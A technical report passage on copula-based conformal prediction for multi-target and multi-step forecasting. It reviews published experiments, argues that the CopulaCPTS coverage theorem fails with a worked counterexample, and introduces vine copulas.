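| Gumbel, θ = 2 (τ = 0.5) | 0.967 | 2.14 | 15% |
| Gumbel, θ = 4 (τ = 0.75) | 0.942 | 1.90 | 5% |
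| Full dependence | 0.900 | 1.64 | 1% |

Even weak dependence, with a Kendall's tau of 0.2, halves the volume. A lower level also requires fewer calibration examples. For the COVID-19 forecasts of Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, with 50 steps and 100 calibration series, the Bonferroni level of 99.8% was too high to give finite intervals. A Gumbel copula with θ = 2 would lower the level to 98.5%. The quantile at that level can be estimated from 100 errors, though the estimate depends on only the largest one or two.

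### Results on eight data sets

Messoudi and colleagues tested the three copulas on eight public data sets with 2 to 16 output variables and between 1,059 and 241,600 examples. They used ten-fold cross-validation, testing on each tenth of the data in turn and using the rest for training and calibration. They kept 10% of each training set for calibration, which is about 95 examples for the smallest data set and 21,700 for the largest. They computed joint coverage at many target levels between 10% and 90% and averaged its difference from the target level. They also reported the median volume of the boxes at a target level of 90%.

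Four of the printed coverage differences look like misprints. For music origin, a data set on where pieces of music come from, the preprint gives average differences of 70.6, 84.8 and 29.0 percentage points. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the average difference over targets from 10% to 90% can be at most 50 points, and according to the text the three curves almost overlap. For sgemm, a data set of program running times, the preprint gives −13.5 points for the empirical copula but describes that curve as perfectly aligned with the target. A later test by the same group found 90.0% coverage on sgemm at a 90% target. In all four cases the exponent of ten should probably be −1 instead of 1, and the table below uses that reading.

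| Data set | Targets | Coverage minus target, in points: independent | Gumbel | Empirical | Median volume: independent | Gumbel | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| music origin | 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 19.7 | 31.9 | 29.0 |
| indoor loc | 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| scpf | 3 | 9.0 | 2.7 | −1.4 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| sgemm | 4 | 25.4 | 3.3 | −0.1 | 0.00117 | 0.00026 | 0.00022 |
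| rf1 | 8 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0036 |
| rf2 | 8 | 6.1 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 0.0026 | 0.00075 | 0.00070 |
| scm1d | 16 | 14.4 | 10.3 | −0.7 | 34,900 | 12,800 | 1,150 |
| scm20d | 16 | 16.8 | 10.2 | −1.3 | 5.4 million | 180,000 | 41,000 |

The independence formula covered too much on every data set, most of all on sgemm, whose four targets are repeated timings of the same program. If the four errors moved together exactly, the formula would exceed the target coverage by about 31 points on average, so the measured excess of 25 points indicates very strong dependence. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025) also found, in a simulation with three targets, that the formula matched the target coverage when the noise was independent and covered too much when it was correlated.

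Gumbel's copula came closer to the target than independence on seven data sets but still exceeded it by about 10 points on the two with 16 targets. This is likely because a single θ describes all 120 pairs of targets, some of which are probably much more dependent than others. The empirical copula has no such restriction and stayed within 1.5 points of the target on every data set.

A box's volume is the product of its interval widths, so modest reductions in width across many targets produce a large reduction in volume. On scm20d, a data set of product prices 20 days ahead, the median box under the empirical copula had less than a hundredth of the volume of the box under independence. Spread evenly over the 16 targets, that reduction makes each interval 26% narrower. The volumes also varied greatly between the ten folds. On scm20d their standard deviation was larger than their average for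 both the Gumbel and the empirical copula.

Music origin is the exception, since independence gave the smallest box there, with a volume of 19.7 against 31.9 for Gumbel. The copulas themselves cannot explain this difference. Because θ is at least 1, the Gumbel level is never above the independence level, so a Gumbel box built from the same scores can never be larger. The difference must have another cause, such as training the networks separately for each copula. The standard deviation of the Gumbel volume across folds was 17.3, so chance could produce a difference of this size.

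In the journal version, Messoudi and colleagues also applied the method to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

### Bounding boxes in object detection

The same group later applied the method to images from vehicle cameras. An object detector draws a rectangle around each car or pedestrian by predicting the positions of the rectangle's four edges. Mukama, Messoudi and colleagues (2024), in *Copula-based conformal prediction for object detection*, used the absolute error of each edge as a score and fitted a copula to the four columns of scores. This gives one rectangle inside the predicted one and another outside it, and all four true edges should lie between them. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the Bonferroni correction, with α/4 for each edge, as the standard choice for this problem.

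To get the scores, Mukama and colleagues matched each detection to a true rectangle if the two overlapped enough and the detector was confident enough. They tested on KITTI, a set of driving images from Germany, and on BDD100K, a larger set from the United States. Besides the Bonferroni correction, they compared the copulas with a method that uses the largest of the four errors as a single score and gives all four edges the same half-width. The average volumes at a joint target of 90% were:

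| Method | KITTI | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 442,000 | 1,620,000 |
| Independence copula | 184,000 | 1,360,000 |
| Gumbel copula | 121,000 | 1,210,000 |
| Largest error as one score | 48,600 | 984,000 |
| Empirical copula | 34,800 | 888,000 |

The empirical copula made each side of the region 47% narrower than the Bonferroni correction did on KITTI and 14% narrower on BDD100K. The sides were also narrower than with the single score, by 8% on KITTI and 3% on BDD100K.

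The KITTI figures are less certain than they look. With four edges, the Bonferroni level is 97.5% and the independence level is 97.4%, yet the Bonferroni region has 2.4 times the volume. Such a large increase from a difference of 0.1 percentage points suggests that a few very large errors determined the widths. The standard deviation of the Bonferroni volume, 499,000, was also larger than its average.

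On BDD100K, the empirical copula's advantage over Bonferroni shrank as the joint coverage target rose. Its region was 48% smaller in volume at a target of 80%, 45% smaller at 90%, 32% smaller at 95% and 11% smaller at 99%. This happens when ordinary errors are dependent but very large ones are not, because misses on different edges then rarely overlap and the Bonferroni correction is only slightly conservative. Under a Gumbel copula, which has upper tail dependence, the advantage would fade much less. An engineer who needs 99% coverage may therefore gain little from a copula, even though the errors are strongly dependent on average.

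The copula can give a much smaller region than a single score when the edges have very different error ranges. In a synthetic test, Mukama and colleagues drew the four edges' errors uniformly from ranges of 0 to 2.8, 0 to 2.5, 0 to 8 and 0 to 2.5. With independent errors and a 90% target, the single score gives every edge a half-width of 7.2, because only the third edge's error can exceed 2.8. The copula sets each edge's half-width to 97.4% of that edge's own range. The single-score region has 21 times the volume of the copula region.

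Neither approach covers objects that the detector misses. A pedestrian without a predicted rectangle has no region, so 90% joint coverage applies only to detected objects. The method also does not cover errors in the type of object.

### Why the coverage has no finite-sample guarantee

The empirical copula's coverage was slightly below the target on six of the eight data sets in 2021. Messoudi and colleagues attributed this to small samples and suggested Gumbel's copula for users who prefer to be cautious. Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau found much larger shortfalls in *Ellipsoidal conformal inference for Multi-Target Regression* (2022), where they tested the empirical copula on 19 data sets at a 90% target. With normalised scores, it covered 90.1% on sgemm, which has 241,600 examples, but 84.3% on scpf, which has 1,137. Coverage was below 80% on six data sets, including oes97, an employment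 survey with 16 targets and a few hundred examples, where it was 62.9%.

The guarantee of split conformal prediction depends on treating the new example exactly like the calibration examples. The copula method treats them differently, because it uses the calibration scores both to set each column's quantiles and to measure what share of the examples fits inside them. A new error, unlike a calibration error, can exceed the largest calibration error.

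Joint coverage can fall well below the target when the calibration set is small. Suppose a forecast has ten steps with independent errors, the calibration set has 100 trips and the joint target is 90%. Setting each half-width to the second largest error at that step excludes at most ten calibration trips, and usually nearly ten, so the empirical copula's estimate of joint coverage is at least 90%. The third largest would exclude about 18, so the method chooses the second largest. But a new trip exceeds the second largest error with probability 2/101 at each step, compared with 1/100 of the calibration trips. True joint coverage is therefore (99/101)^10, or about 82%. With 1,000 calibration trips it rises to about 89.5%.

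Dependence between the errors also affects the loss. If the ten errors always have the same rank, the method uses the 90th smallest of 100 errors at every step, and the coverage is 90/101, or about 89%. The loss is greatest when the errors are weakly dependent and there are many targets, which is also when a copula helps least.

With very few calibration examples, no per-target level is high enough to reach the intended joint coverage. If Messoudi and colleagues kept a tenth of the training data for calibration in 2022, as they had in 2021, oes97 had only about 30 calibration examples. A box that extended to the largest of 30 errors for each of 16 independent targets would have joint coverage of (30/31)^16, or 59%, close to the measured 62.9%. The Bonferroni correction would need at least 159 examples. With 30, it would return an infinite box, which is useless as a prediction but makes the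 lack of data obvious.

Mukama and colleagues corrected for the new example by multiplying each level by (n + 1)/n, which raises each half-width by one rank. In the example with 100 trips, the half-widths become the largest errors, and joint coverage rises from 82% to (100/101)^10, or 90.5%. For the empirical copula with a common level, this correction restores almost the whole guarantee, as the following argument proves:

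1. Rank the new example together with the n calibration examples at every step, and call an example's highest rank over all steps its worst rank.
2. Adding the new example raises any calibration rank by at most one. At least (1 − α)n calibration examples had worst ranks no higher than the uncorrected threshold, so they are all within the corrected one.
3. Pick the (1 − α)n examples with the lowest worst ranks out of all n + 1, rounding up if necessary. By exchangeability, the new example is among them with probability at least (1 − α)n/(n + 1).
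4. If it is among them, its worst rank is also within the corrected threshold, so it lies in the box.

With 100 trips, the coverage is at least 89.1%. The argument holds only if every step uses the same level and the half-width is infinite whenever the corrected rank does not exist. Rousseau and Messoudi (2026) also rank the new example together with the calibration examples in *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, as part of a method with a full guarantee.

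Even with unlimited data, a parametric copula gives the right coverage only if the errors follow that family, as Rousseau and Messoudi note. Correcting for the new example does not solve this problem. In the earlier ten-step example, assuming Gumbel's copula when the errors followed Clayton's gave 77% joint coverage instead of 90%. Gumbel's copula did not cover too little on any of the eight data sets in 2021, but that result depended on the data.

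The group has also acknowledged a limit unrelated to coverage. In *(Inductive) Conformal prediction*, Destercke, Messoudi and Rousseau (2022) call the method essentially a combination of one-target inferences, because a copula can change the widths of the box but the region is always a box. If two normal errors have a correlation of 0.9, the outcomes lie near a diagonal line, and the smallest square with 90% joint coverage has about twice the area of the smallest ellipse with the same coverage.

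One way to restore a guarantee is to calibrate the finished regions again. Cyusa Mukama, Messoudi and colleagues (2025) found in *Hierarchical Copula-based Conformal Prediction and Exact Validity via Nested Prediction Regions* that this effectively removes the bias of an estimated copula if there are enough data. Another, which Sun and Yu proposed in 2022, is to split the calibration set and use one part for the ranks and the other for the copula.

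## Two calibration sets and a claimed guarantee, 2022 to 2024

One cause of low coverage in the copula method is that the same examples are used to set the quantiles and to measure how many examples fit inside them. Splitting the calibration set removes this cause. CopulaCPTS (copula conformal prediction for time series) became known for this split, but its first version, which Sun described in her September 2022 survey, used a single calibration set. That version differed from the empirical-copula method of Messoudi and colleagues mainly in allowing a different level at each step.

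The survey includes a short proof that this version reaches its target coverage, but the proof is wrong. It sets the probability that a new forecast stays inside the region equal to C(F_1(s_1), …, F_k(s_k)), where s_1, …, s_k are the errors of that forecast. This quantity changes from one new forecast to the next, so it is not the coverage probability. The next step in the proof is to bound this quantity from below by the value of C at the edges of the region. For a forecast inside the region, the quantity is at most that value, because a copula never rises when its arguments fall.

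In a preprint of the same year, Sun and Yu kept the name but replaced both the algorithm and the proof. The new version uses two calibration sets and an imaginary calibration example with infinite errors. Sun and Yu state a theorem that joint coverage is at least 1 − α for a calibration set of any size. *Copula Conformal prediction for multi-step time series prediction*, the peer-reviewed version for the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference, still claims a finite-sample guarantee in its abstract.

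### The algorithm, line by line

CopulaCPTS starts with a trained model that forecasts k steps and with held-out series for measuring its errors. When a step has several coordinates, such as those of a vehicle's position on a map, the error is the straight-line distance between the predicted and true positions, and the interval becomes a disc in two dimensions or a ball in three.

1. Split the held-out series at random into a distribution set of m series and a copula set of n series.
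2. Run the model on all of them and record the error s_ij of series i at step j.
3. For each step, estimate the distribution of the error from the distribution set alone: F̂_j(s) = (τ + number of errors at step j below s)/(m + 1). Here τ is a random number between 0 and 1, which the code fixes at 1.
4. Turn every error in the copula set into a level, u_ij = F̂_j(s_ij).
5. Build the empirical copula of these levels with one extra point at infinity: C(u_1, …, u_k) = (number of copula-set series with u_ij < u_j at every step)/(n + 1).
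6. Among all combinations of levels for which C(u_1, …, u_k) is at least 1 − α, take the one with the smallest sum u_1 + … + u_k.
7. Turn each chosen level back into a distance q_j by reversing F̂_j. The region at step j is the ball of radius q_j around the prediction.

Suppose the errors at step 1 in the distribution set are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 metres. An error of 1.0 metre in the copula set has three of these below it, so with τ = 1 its level is (1 + 3)/5 = 0.8. To include that series, the box needs a radius of at least 1.0 metre at step 1, and inverting F̂_1 rounds this up to 1.4, the next error in the distribution set. An error of 2.0 metres exceeds all four, so a box built this way needs an infinite radius at step 1 to include that series.

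The point at infinity stands for the new forecast. It adds 1 to the denominator but never lies inside a finite box, so it has the same effect as the n + 1 in the ordinary conformal rule. For a 90% target, the box must contain 90 of the 99 series when n = 99, and all nine when n = 9.

The split makes the n + 1 lists of levels exchangeable, as Sun and Yu intended. The functions F̂_j come from other data, so they treat the series in the copula set and the new series in exactly the same way. But each task has only part of the data. Sun and Yu used equal halves throughout and advise using the method only when calibration data are plentiful.

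Step 6 is the hardest to carry out. The sum of the levels is only a proxy for the size of the region, since raising a level from 95% to 96% may add centimetres to the radius one step ahead and metres thirty steps ahead. No formula gives the minimum, so Sun and Yu search for it by gradient descent, which improves a guess by repeated small adjustments. They replace the yes-or-no test of whether a series is inside the box with a smooth curve and make 500 adjustments, which takes a few seconds.

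The printed formula for this search differs from the algorithm in two ways. It leaves out the point at infinity, so with 50 series it requires 45 inside the box instead of 46. Its value also falls as coverage falls, so minimising it literally would shrink the region to nothing. The program presumably penalises the distance from the target instead.

### Experiments on particles, drones, COVID-19 and vehicles

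Sun and Yu tested the method on two simulated and two real data sets, with a joint coverage target of 90% and three runs each. One simulation models interacting particles, forecast 25 steps ahead at two noise levels. The other models a drone following a path, forecast ten steps ahead in three dimensions. Each simulated data set has 5,000 trajectories, with 2,250 for training, 2,250 for calibration (1,125 each in the distribution set and the copula set) and 500 for testing.

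The COVID-19 data are the daily case counts that Stankevičiūtė and colleagues had used. The forecasts cover 50 days, with 200 series for training, 100 for calibration and 80 for testing. Argoverse is a collection of traffic scenes from Miami and Pittsburgh. The task is to predict a vehicle's path over the next three seconds, in 30 steps, from the previous two seconds. LaneGCN, a strong existing forecasting model, made the predictions. Sun and Yu held out 20,594 scenes from its training and tested on another 39,472.

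The main comparisons are with CF-RNN, which applies the Bonferroni correction, and with the empirical copula method of Messoudi and colleagues, which uses one calibration set. Each cell gives joint coverage, then the average size of the region, which is a volume for the drone and an area otherwise.

| Data set | CF-RNN | One-set copula | CopulaCPTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, low noise | 97.3%, 1.97 | 86.9%, 0.63 | 91.3%, 1.08 |
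| Particles, high noise | 94.5%, 5.80 | 88.6%, 4.67 | 90.6%, 5.27 |
| Drone | 91.6%, 32.2 | 89.2%, 16.9 | 90.0%, 17.1 |
| COVID-19 | 95.4%, 610 | 90.8%, 414 | 90.5%, 409 |
| Argoverse | 98.8%, 397 | 89.7%, 107 | 90.2%, 127 |

CopulaCPTS averaged at least 90% coverage on every data set, with smaller regions than CF-RNN. Two methods without conformal calibration did worse. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off, covered 28% of the Argoverse paths. A jackknife method, which estimates how forecasts would change if parts of the training data were missing, covered 92.6% of them, but its regions had seven times the area of those from CopulaCPTS.

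The largest gain was on Argoverse, where the Bonferroni correction needs 99.67% coverage at each of 30 steps. The area fell from 397 to 127, a reduction of 68%, but the paper's text describes the region as "40% sharper", which does not match the table. The text may be referring to the radius, which would be 43% smaller if every disc shrank by the same factor, but the paper measures size on this data set by area. Compared with the one-set copula, the second calibration set raised coverage by half a percentage point and the area by 18%, though three runs are too few to say much about either difference.

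Some other numbers in the paper are less reliable than they look. For the low-noise particles, the main table gives CF-RNN an area of 1.97. According to the appendix, that figure comes from applying CF-RNN's correction to a different forecasting network from the one CopulaCPTS used. With the same network, CF-RNN's area is 1.2, so CopulaCPTS reduces the area by 10% instead of 45%.

The appendix also compares forecasts of the drone's path over 1, 5 and 15 steps. CF-RNN has a proven coverage guarantee of 90%, but its coverage here is 100%, 77.8% and 66.7%. The 77.8% figure has a standard deviation of 19.2 points, which is what three runs with coverage of two thirds, two thirds and one would give. Each run seems to have counted only about three cases, too few to compare the methods as forecasts get longer. On the particle data, Sun and Yu report that their regions were 30% smaller in area than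 CF-RNN's at 20 steps and more than 50% smaller at 25.

The results for the one-set copula are also hard to explain at a joint target of 99%. On the drone data it covered 94.5%, with a standard deviation of half a point over the three runs. Sun and Yu use such shortfalls to justify a second calibration set. But the one-set method uses a common level for all steps, so using the same data twice loses little coverage. As the earlier proof for the rank correction shows, raising each half-width by one rank would restore almost the whole guarantee. At any one step, a new forecast's error falls between the original and raised half-widths with probability 1/(n + 1). With ten steps and 2,250 calibration series, the loss is therefore at most about half a percentage point, and coverage should average at least 98.5%. Something else must have lowered it, such as a search that stopped at too low a level.

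### Fifty series for each task

The COVID-19 data set had the fewest calibration series, with 50 in the distribution set and 50 in the copula set. Coverage fell below 90% in one of the three runs. Sun and Yu present this as a possible failure case when data are scarce, because the estimates then depend heavily on the random split.

Coverage averaged 90.5% over the three runs, but the test was too small to show whether true coverage reached 90%. With 80 test series, a region whose true coverage is exactly 90% will show less than 90% about 41% of the time, so it is not surprising that one of the three runs fell below the target. A true coverage of 87% or 88% would also be hard to distinguish from 90%.

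A calculation later in this section suggests that 50 series and 50 steps could leave coverage far below the target. That probably did not happen here because the errors are strongly dependent. A district with many cases tends to have large absolute errors on all 50 days, so a few districts determine the whole region. The method that Messoudi and colleagues proposed in 2022, which fits an ellipsoid to the errors, also did better on these data than on most others. Its region covered 93.3% and was little more than half the size of the CopulaCPTS region, whereas the CopulaCPTS region was smaller on the high-noise particles, the drone and Argoverse.

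### The proof of validity

Ordinary split conformal prediction works because a new score is equally likely to hold any rank among n + 1 scores. Sun and Yu try to extend this argument to lists of k levels. For two such lists u and v, u ⪯ v means that every entry of u is at most the corresponding entry of v. A forecast is inside the region exactly when its list u satisfies u ⪯ u*, where u* is the list of chosen levels. The proof has four steps.

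1. For any set of lists, define its quantile Q as the list with the smallest sum such that a share of at least 1 − α of the set lies ⪯ Q. The levels chosen by CopulaCPTS are the quantile of the copula set plus the point at infinity.
2. Replace the point at infinity by the new forecast's own list, u_new, and compute the quantile again. The proof claims that u_new is inside the original box exactly when it is inside the recomputed one.
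3. It describes this as the condition that u_new is among the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ smallest lists.
4. By exchangeability, the rank of u_new is uniform, so the probability is ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

For k = 1, every step is correct, and the result is the standard theorem that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove. The replacement in step 2 is harmless because raising a single score from above the threshold to infinity doesn't change the threshold.

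When the lists have two or more entries, steps 3 and 4 refer to ranks that do not exist, because ⪯ is a partial order and leaves some pairs unordered. For example, (0.9, 0.2) is worse than (0.3, 0.8) at the first forecast step but better at the second, so neither is ⪯ the other, and exchangeability does not determine which is smaller.

Step 2 also fails, for a reason that does not involve ranks. It relies on the quantile not changing when u* ⪯ u_new, meaning that the new forecast exceeds the chosen level at every step. But a forecast leaves the region if it exceeds the level at even one step. The proof does not cover forecasts that exceed the level at some steps but not others, which are the usual kind of miss.

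A counterexample needs only two trips in the copula set. Suppose their levels are (0.2, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.3) and the target is two thirds, so the box must hold two of three points. With the third point at infinity, the box must hold both trips, which gives u* = (0.6, 0.5). A new trip at (0.3, 0.7) is outside this box because 0.7 exceeds 0.5. If the new trip replaces the point at infinity, the box may hold any two of the three trips. The box with the smallest sum of levels is then (0.3, 0.7), which holds the first trip and the new one. The new trip is therefore inside the recomputed box but outside the original, which contradicts step 2.

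Part of the argument can be saved. The recomputed box treats all n + 1 trips alike and holds at least a share 1 − α of them, so by exchangeability it contains the new trip with probability at least 1 − α. But computing that box requires knowing the new trip's outcome, which is what is being predicted. CopulaCPTS instead returns a box that fits tightly around only the n old trips.

### Nine trips and independent steps

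The proof has a gap, and a small example shows that the theorem itself is false. There appears to be no published criticism of the theorem and no correction or reply from Sun and Yu, so the calculation is this report's own.

Suppose a forecaster knows the error distribution at every step exactly, so the distribution set isn't needed. The copula set has n = 9 trips, the joint target is 90%, and the errors at different steps are independent. The box must contain nine of ten points, which are the nine trips and the point at infinity, so it must contain all nine trips. The smallest such box extends to the highest of the nine levels at each step.

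At any one step, the new trip has the highest of the ten levels with probability 1/10, so it stays inside with probability 9/10. The steps are independent, so the probability of staying inside at both of two steps is 0.9² = 81%. For ten steps it is 0.9^10 ≈ 35%. The theorem's claimed coverage is 90% in both cases. Ten separate 90% intervals with no correction also have 35% joint coverage. The figures match because the highest of nine uniform levels averages 0.9, so CopulaCPTS has returned ten intervals of about 90% each.

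Counting record holders gives the same answer and also works when errors are dependent. A record holder is a trip that has the largest error of the ten at some step. The new trip misses exactly when it is a record holder, and each of the ten trips is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of a miss is the average number of record holders divided by ten. If one trip always has the largest error at every step, the miss probability is 1/10 and the guarantee is exact. If errors are independent across steps, there are 1.9 record holders on average with two steps and 6.5 with ten. If no trip ever has the largest error at more than one step, all ten trips are record holders in a ten-step forecast, so the forecast always misses.

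Estimating the distributions helps a little, because the algorithm rounds each radius up to the next error in the distribution set. With the definitions in the proof and nine trips in each half, coverage at a single step rises from 90% to 95.3%. Joint coverage is then 90.8% for two independent steps, which meets the target, but only 62% for ten. Most of these boxes are also useless, because a radius is infinite whenever the largest of the 18 errors at that step is in the copula set, which happens half the time. With ten steps, at least one radius is infinite in 99.9% of draws. If the distribution set has 999 trips instead of nine, the rounding hardly matters, and coverage is 81% for two steps and 35% for ten.

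The fault is in step 6 of the algorithm, which allows a free choice of levels. The paper states that any levels satisfying the constraint on C are acceptable, and uses the sum only to choose among them. But the search uses the copula set to choose the levels, so it fits each edge of the box to the trips in that set. Using a single level for all steps would remove this choice. Each trip would then have one score, its highest level at any step, and the trips could be ranked by that score. In the example, the common level would average 98.9% over ten steps, and joint coverage would be exactly 90%.

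Sun and Yu ran this comparison themselves, for a different reason. They wanted to know whether letting the levels vary makes the region smaller.

| Data set | Common level | Free levels |
|---|---|---|
| Particles, low noise | 91.7%, 1.13 | 91.5%, 1.06 |
| Particles, high noise | 92.1%, 4.89 | 90.3%, 4.50 |
| Drone | 90.3%, 15.9 | 90.0%, 16.5 |
| COVID-19 | 92.9%, 498 | 92.1%, 429 |
| Argoverse | 90.2%, 117 | 90.4%, 127 |

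Coverage was lower with free levels on four of the five data sets, as expected from the counterexample, but the differences were mostly smaller than the variation between runs. The region was also larger with free levels on two of the data sets, which can happen because the search minimises the sum of the levels, not the area. Sun and Yu concluded that the two searches performed about equally, and kept the one with free levels, which their theorem does not cover.

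### Why large calibration sets hide the shortfall

If the box must hold all n trips in the copula set, the new trip has a 1/(n + 1) probability of exceeding the highest old level at any given step. By Boole's inequality, the probability of a miss over k steps is at most k/(n + 1). For ten steps, this bound is 100% with nine trips and 1% with 999. But with 999 trips, a 90% target lets the search leave out 99 of them, and choosing which ones to leave out also lowers coverage.

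When there are two steps and the errors move in opposite directions, so that the level at step 2 is always 1 minus the level at step 1, the true coverage has an exact formula. A trip is inside the box when its level at step 1 lies between 1 − u_2 and u_1, which has probability u_1 + u_2 − 1. CopulaCPTS minimises u_1 + u_2, so in this case it picks the box with the lowest true coverage among those that hold enough calibration trips.

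Geometrically, it picks the shortest stretch of the line from 0 to 1 that contains the required number of n random points. Let r be the number of points it may leave out. The part of the line outside the stretch consists of r + 2 of the n + 1 gaps between neighbouring points (counting those at the two ends), and each gap averages 1/(n + 1). For a stretch whose position is fixed in advance, the probability of a miss is therefore (r + 2)/(n + 1). Sliding the stretch along by one point exchanges one gap for another, so the outside length changes like a random walk with r steps. The search picks the largest value along the walk, which gives

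P(miss) = [r + 1 + (2r + 1) × B(r)/4^r]/(n + 1),

where B(r) = (2r)!/(r!)² is the number of ways to choose r objects from 2r. For a 90% target the results are:

| Trips in the copula set | Trips the box must hold | Joint coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 80.0% |
| 19 | 18 | 82.5% |
| 99 | 90 | 86.5% |
| 999 | 900 | 88.9% |
| 9,999 | 9,000 | 89.6% |

The shortfall is close to 2√(α/(πn)), where n is the number of trips, so using four times as many trips halves it. Forecast errors seldom move in opposite directions, and positive dependence between them reduces the shortfall. More forecast steps increase it because the search has more edges to move.

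These sizes explain why the experiments did not expose the problem. With 1,125 trajectories in the copula set, as in the simulated data, the two-step example loses about one percentage point of coverage. Each run had 500 test trajectories, so the measured coverage had a standard error of 1.3 points. On Argoverse, the copula set had about 10,000 scenes, which would reduce the loss in the same example to less than half a point. CopulaCPTS can therefore come close to a 90% target when its copula set has more than a thousand series, though no theorem guarantees it.

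A stricter target brings the problem back, because the problem depends on how many calibration examples lie outside the box. With 99 trips and a 99% target, the box has to hold all of them. Ten independent steps then have a joint coverage of 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the region would fail in about one forecast in ten instead of one in a hundred.

### How later papers treat the guarantee

Later work has mostly taken the theorem as proved. In a review of multi-target methods, Wen and colleagues fault Messoudi and colleagues for having no coverage guarantee and credit Sun and Yu with one for finite data. They object that minimising the sum of the levels in Sun and Yu's method, CopulaCPTS, does nothing to balance coverage between targets, that there is no clear way to solve the search problem, and that even an approximate solution takes a lot of computation.

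The nearest published result on the underlying problem does not discuss the theorem. Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*, study regions with several thresholds fitted to the same calibration data. They use scenario theory, a branch of optimisation that bounds how often a decision based on sampled constraints will violate a new one. Applied to a box with one half-width per step, their method works as follows:

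1. Find the smallest box that holds all n calibration examples.
2. Remove the examples that determine its edges, which are the ones with the largest error at some step. If there are fewer than k of them, remove others by a fixed rule until k are gone.
3. Find the smallest box for the rest, and repeat the removal ρ times in all.

They prove that the average probability of a miss is at most k(ρ + 1)/(n + 1), assuming that the examples are exchangeable and the optimisation problem is convex with a single solution. With ρ = 0, the bound is the k/(n + 1) found above, and the two-step example with opposite errors attains it.

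Unlike CopulaCPTS, the method uses a rule set in advance to decide which examples to drop, so its correction for k thresholds is explicit. For ten steps, 999 examples and a 90% target, it allows ρ = 9 and removes 90 examples, leaving a box that holds 909, whereas CopulaCPTS would require 900. Lützow and colleagues also prove that the box never extends beyond the Bonferroni box from the same data, so the correction does not undo the gain from dependence. In their introduction, they list copula methods, including Sun and Yu's, among approaches that either have only approximate guarantees or set the shape of the region on separate data, without saying which applies to CopulaCPTS.

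Their formula also gives the smallest calibration set for which the method has any guarantee, n = k/α − 1, the same minimum as for the Bonferroni correction. Two steps at a 90% target require 19 examples, whereas CopulaCPTS requires only nine. For the 50-day COVID-19 forecasts the minimum is 499, about ten times the 50 series in Sun and Yu's copula set.

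## Vine copulas for many steps, 2002 to 2025

Estimating a copula by counting needs many calibration examples, while a one-parameter formula such as Gumbel's treats every pair of steps alike. Vine copulas compromise by building the copula of k steps out of two-variable copulas, each of which can have its own family and strength of dependence.

Bedford and Cooke (2002), in *Vines*, developed the general construction from earlier work by Harry Joe. They wanted to help experts describe dependence between uncertain quantities when there are few data. An expert who fills in a correlation matrix can easily enter an impossible combination of values. If steps 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and so do steps 2 and 3, then the correlation between steps 1 and 3 must be at least 0.62. With a vine, the expert instead gives the correlation between steps 1 and 3 that remains once step 2 is known, and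 this can be any number from −1 to 1. Aas, Czado and colleagues (2006), in *Pair-copula constructions of multiple dependence*, showed how to fit such models to data. The paper appeared in a journal in 2009, and most applications of vines came after that.

### Three steps from three pairs

Let u_1, u_2 and u_3 be the levels of the errors at three steps, with copula density c(u_1, u_2, u_3). The construction has three parts:

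1. Fix the level at step 2. Each level is uniform and so has density 1, which means that c(u_1, u_2, u_3) is also the joint density of the levels at steps 1 and 3, given u_2.
2. Apply Sklar's theorem to this conditional distribution. Its density is the density of u_1 given u_2, times the density of u_3 given u_2, times a copula density c_13|2, which describes the dependence between steps 1 and 3 that remains once step 2 is known.
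3. The density of u_1 given u_2 is c_12(u_1, u_2), again because u_2 has density 1. In the same way, the density of u_3 given u_2 is c_23(u_2, u_3).

Multiplying these gives

c(u_1, u_2, u_3) = c_12(u_1, u_2) × c_23(u_2, u_3) × c_13|2(u_1|2, u_3|2).

The arguments of the last factor are conditional levels. The number u_1|2 is the probability that the error at step 1 is at or below its observed value, given the error at step 2. It is the derivative of the copula with respect to the conditioning variable:

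u_1|2 = h(u_1 | u_2) = ∂C_12(u_1, u_2)/∂u_2.

For a Gaussian copula with correlation ρ, this is h(u_1 | u_2) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(u_1) − ρ Φ⁻¹(u_2))/√(1 − ρ²)). Suppose ρ = 0.8 and a vehicle's error at step 1 is at the 90% level. If its error at step 2 is also at the 90% level, the conditional level at step 1 is 0.67, because a large error at step 1 is common when the error at step 2 is also large. If the error at step 2 is at the 50% level, the conditional level is 0.98.

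More steps require more layers, which the literature calls trees. The fourth step adds a factor c_14|23, which depends on the level of step 1 given steps 2 and 3. Aas and colleagues compute this level by differentiating C_13|2 in the same way, with u_1|2 and u_3|2 as arguments, so each layer supplies the inputs to the next.

A vine on k steps has k(k − 1)/2 pair copulas, which is 45 for ten steps and 300 for twenty-five. The pairs can also be arranged in different ways. Three steps allow three arrangements, since any of the three can be the one to condition on. A formula given by Vatter and Nagler (2025), in *Throwing Vines at the Wall*, puts the number at 24 for four steps, 480 for five and about 490 trillion for ten. (Aas and colleagues counted 240 for five, which is too few.)

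### Why a chain suits a forecast

A D-vine is a natural arrangement for steps ordered in time. Its first layer joins each step to the next. The second joins steps two apart, given the step between them. The third joins steps three apart, given the two between them, and so on. The order of the steps in the first layer determines all the later layers. For ten steps, the number of pair copulas falls by one per layer, from 9 to 1.

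Errors at neighbouring steps are usually the most alike, so the first layer should hold most of the dependence. If steps 1 and 3 are independent given step 2, then c_13|2 equals 1 everywhere and disappears from the product. Cutting, or truncating, the vine after the first layer sets every later factor to 1:

c(u_1, …, u_k) = c_12(u_1, u_2) × c_23(u_2, u_3) × … × c_(k−1)k(u_(k−1), u_k).

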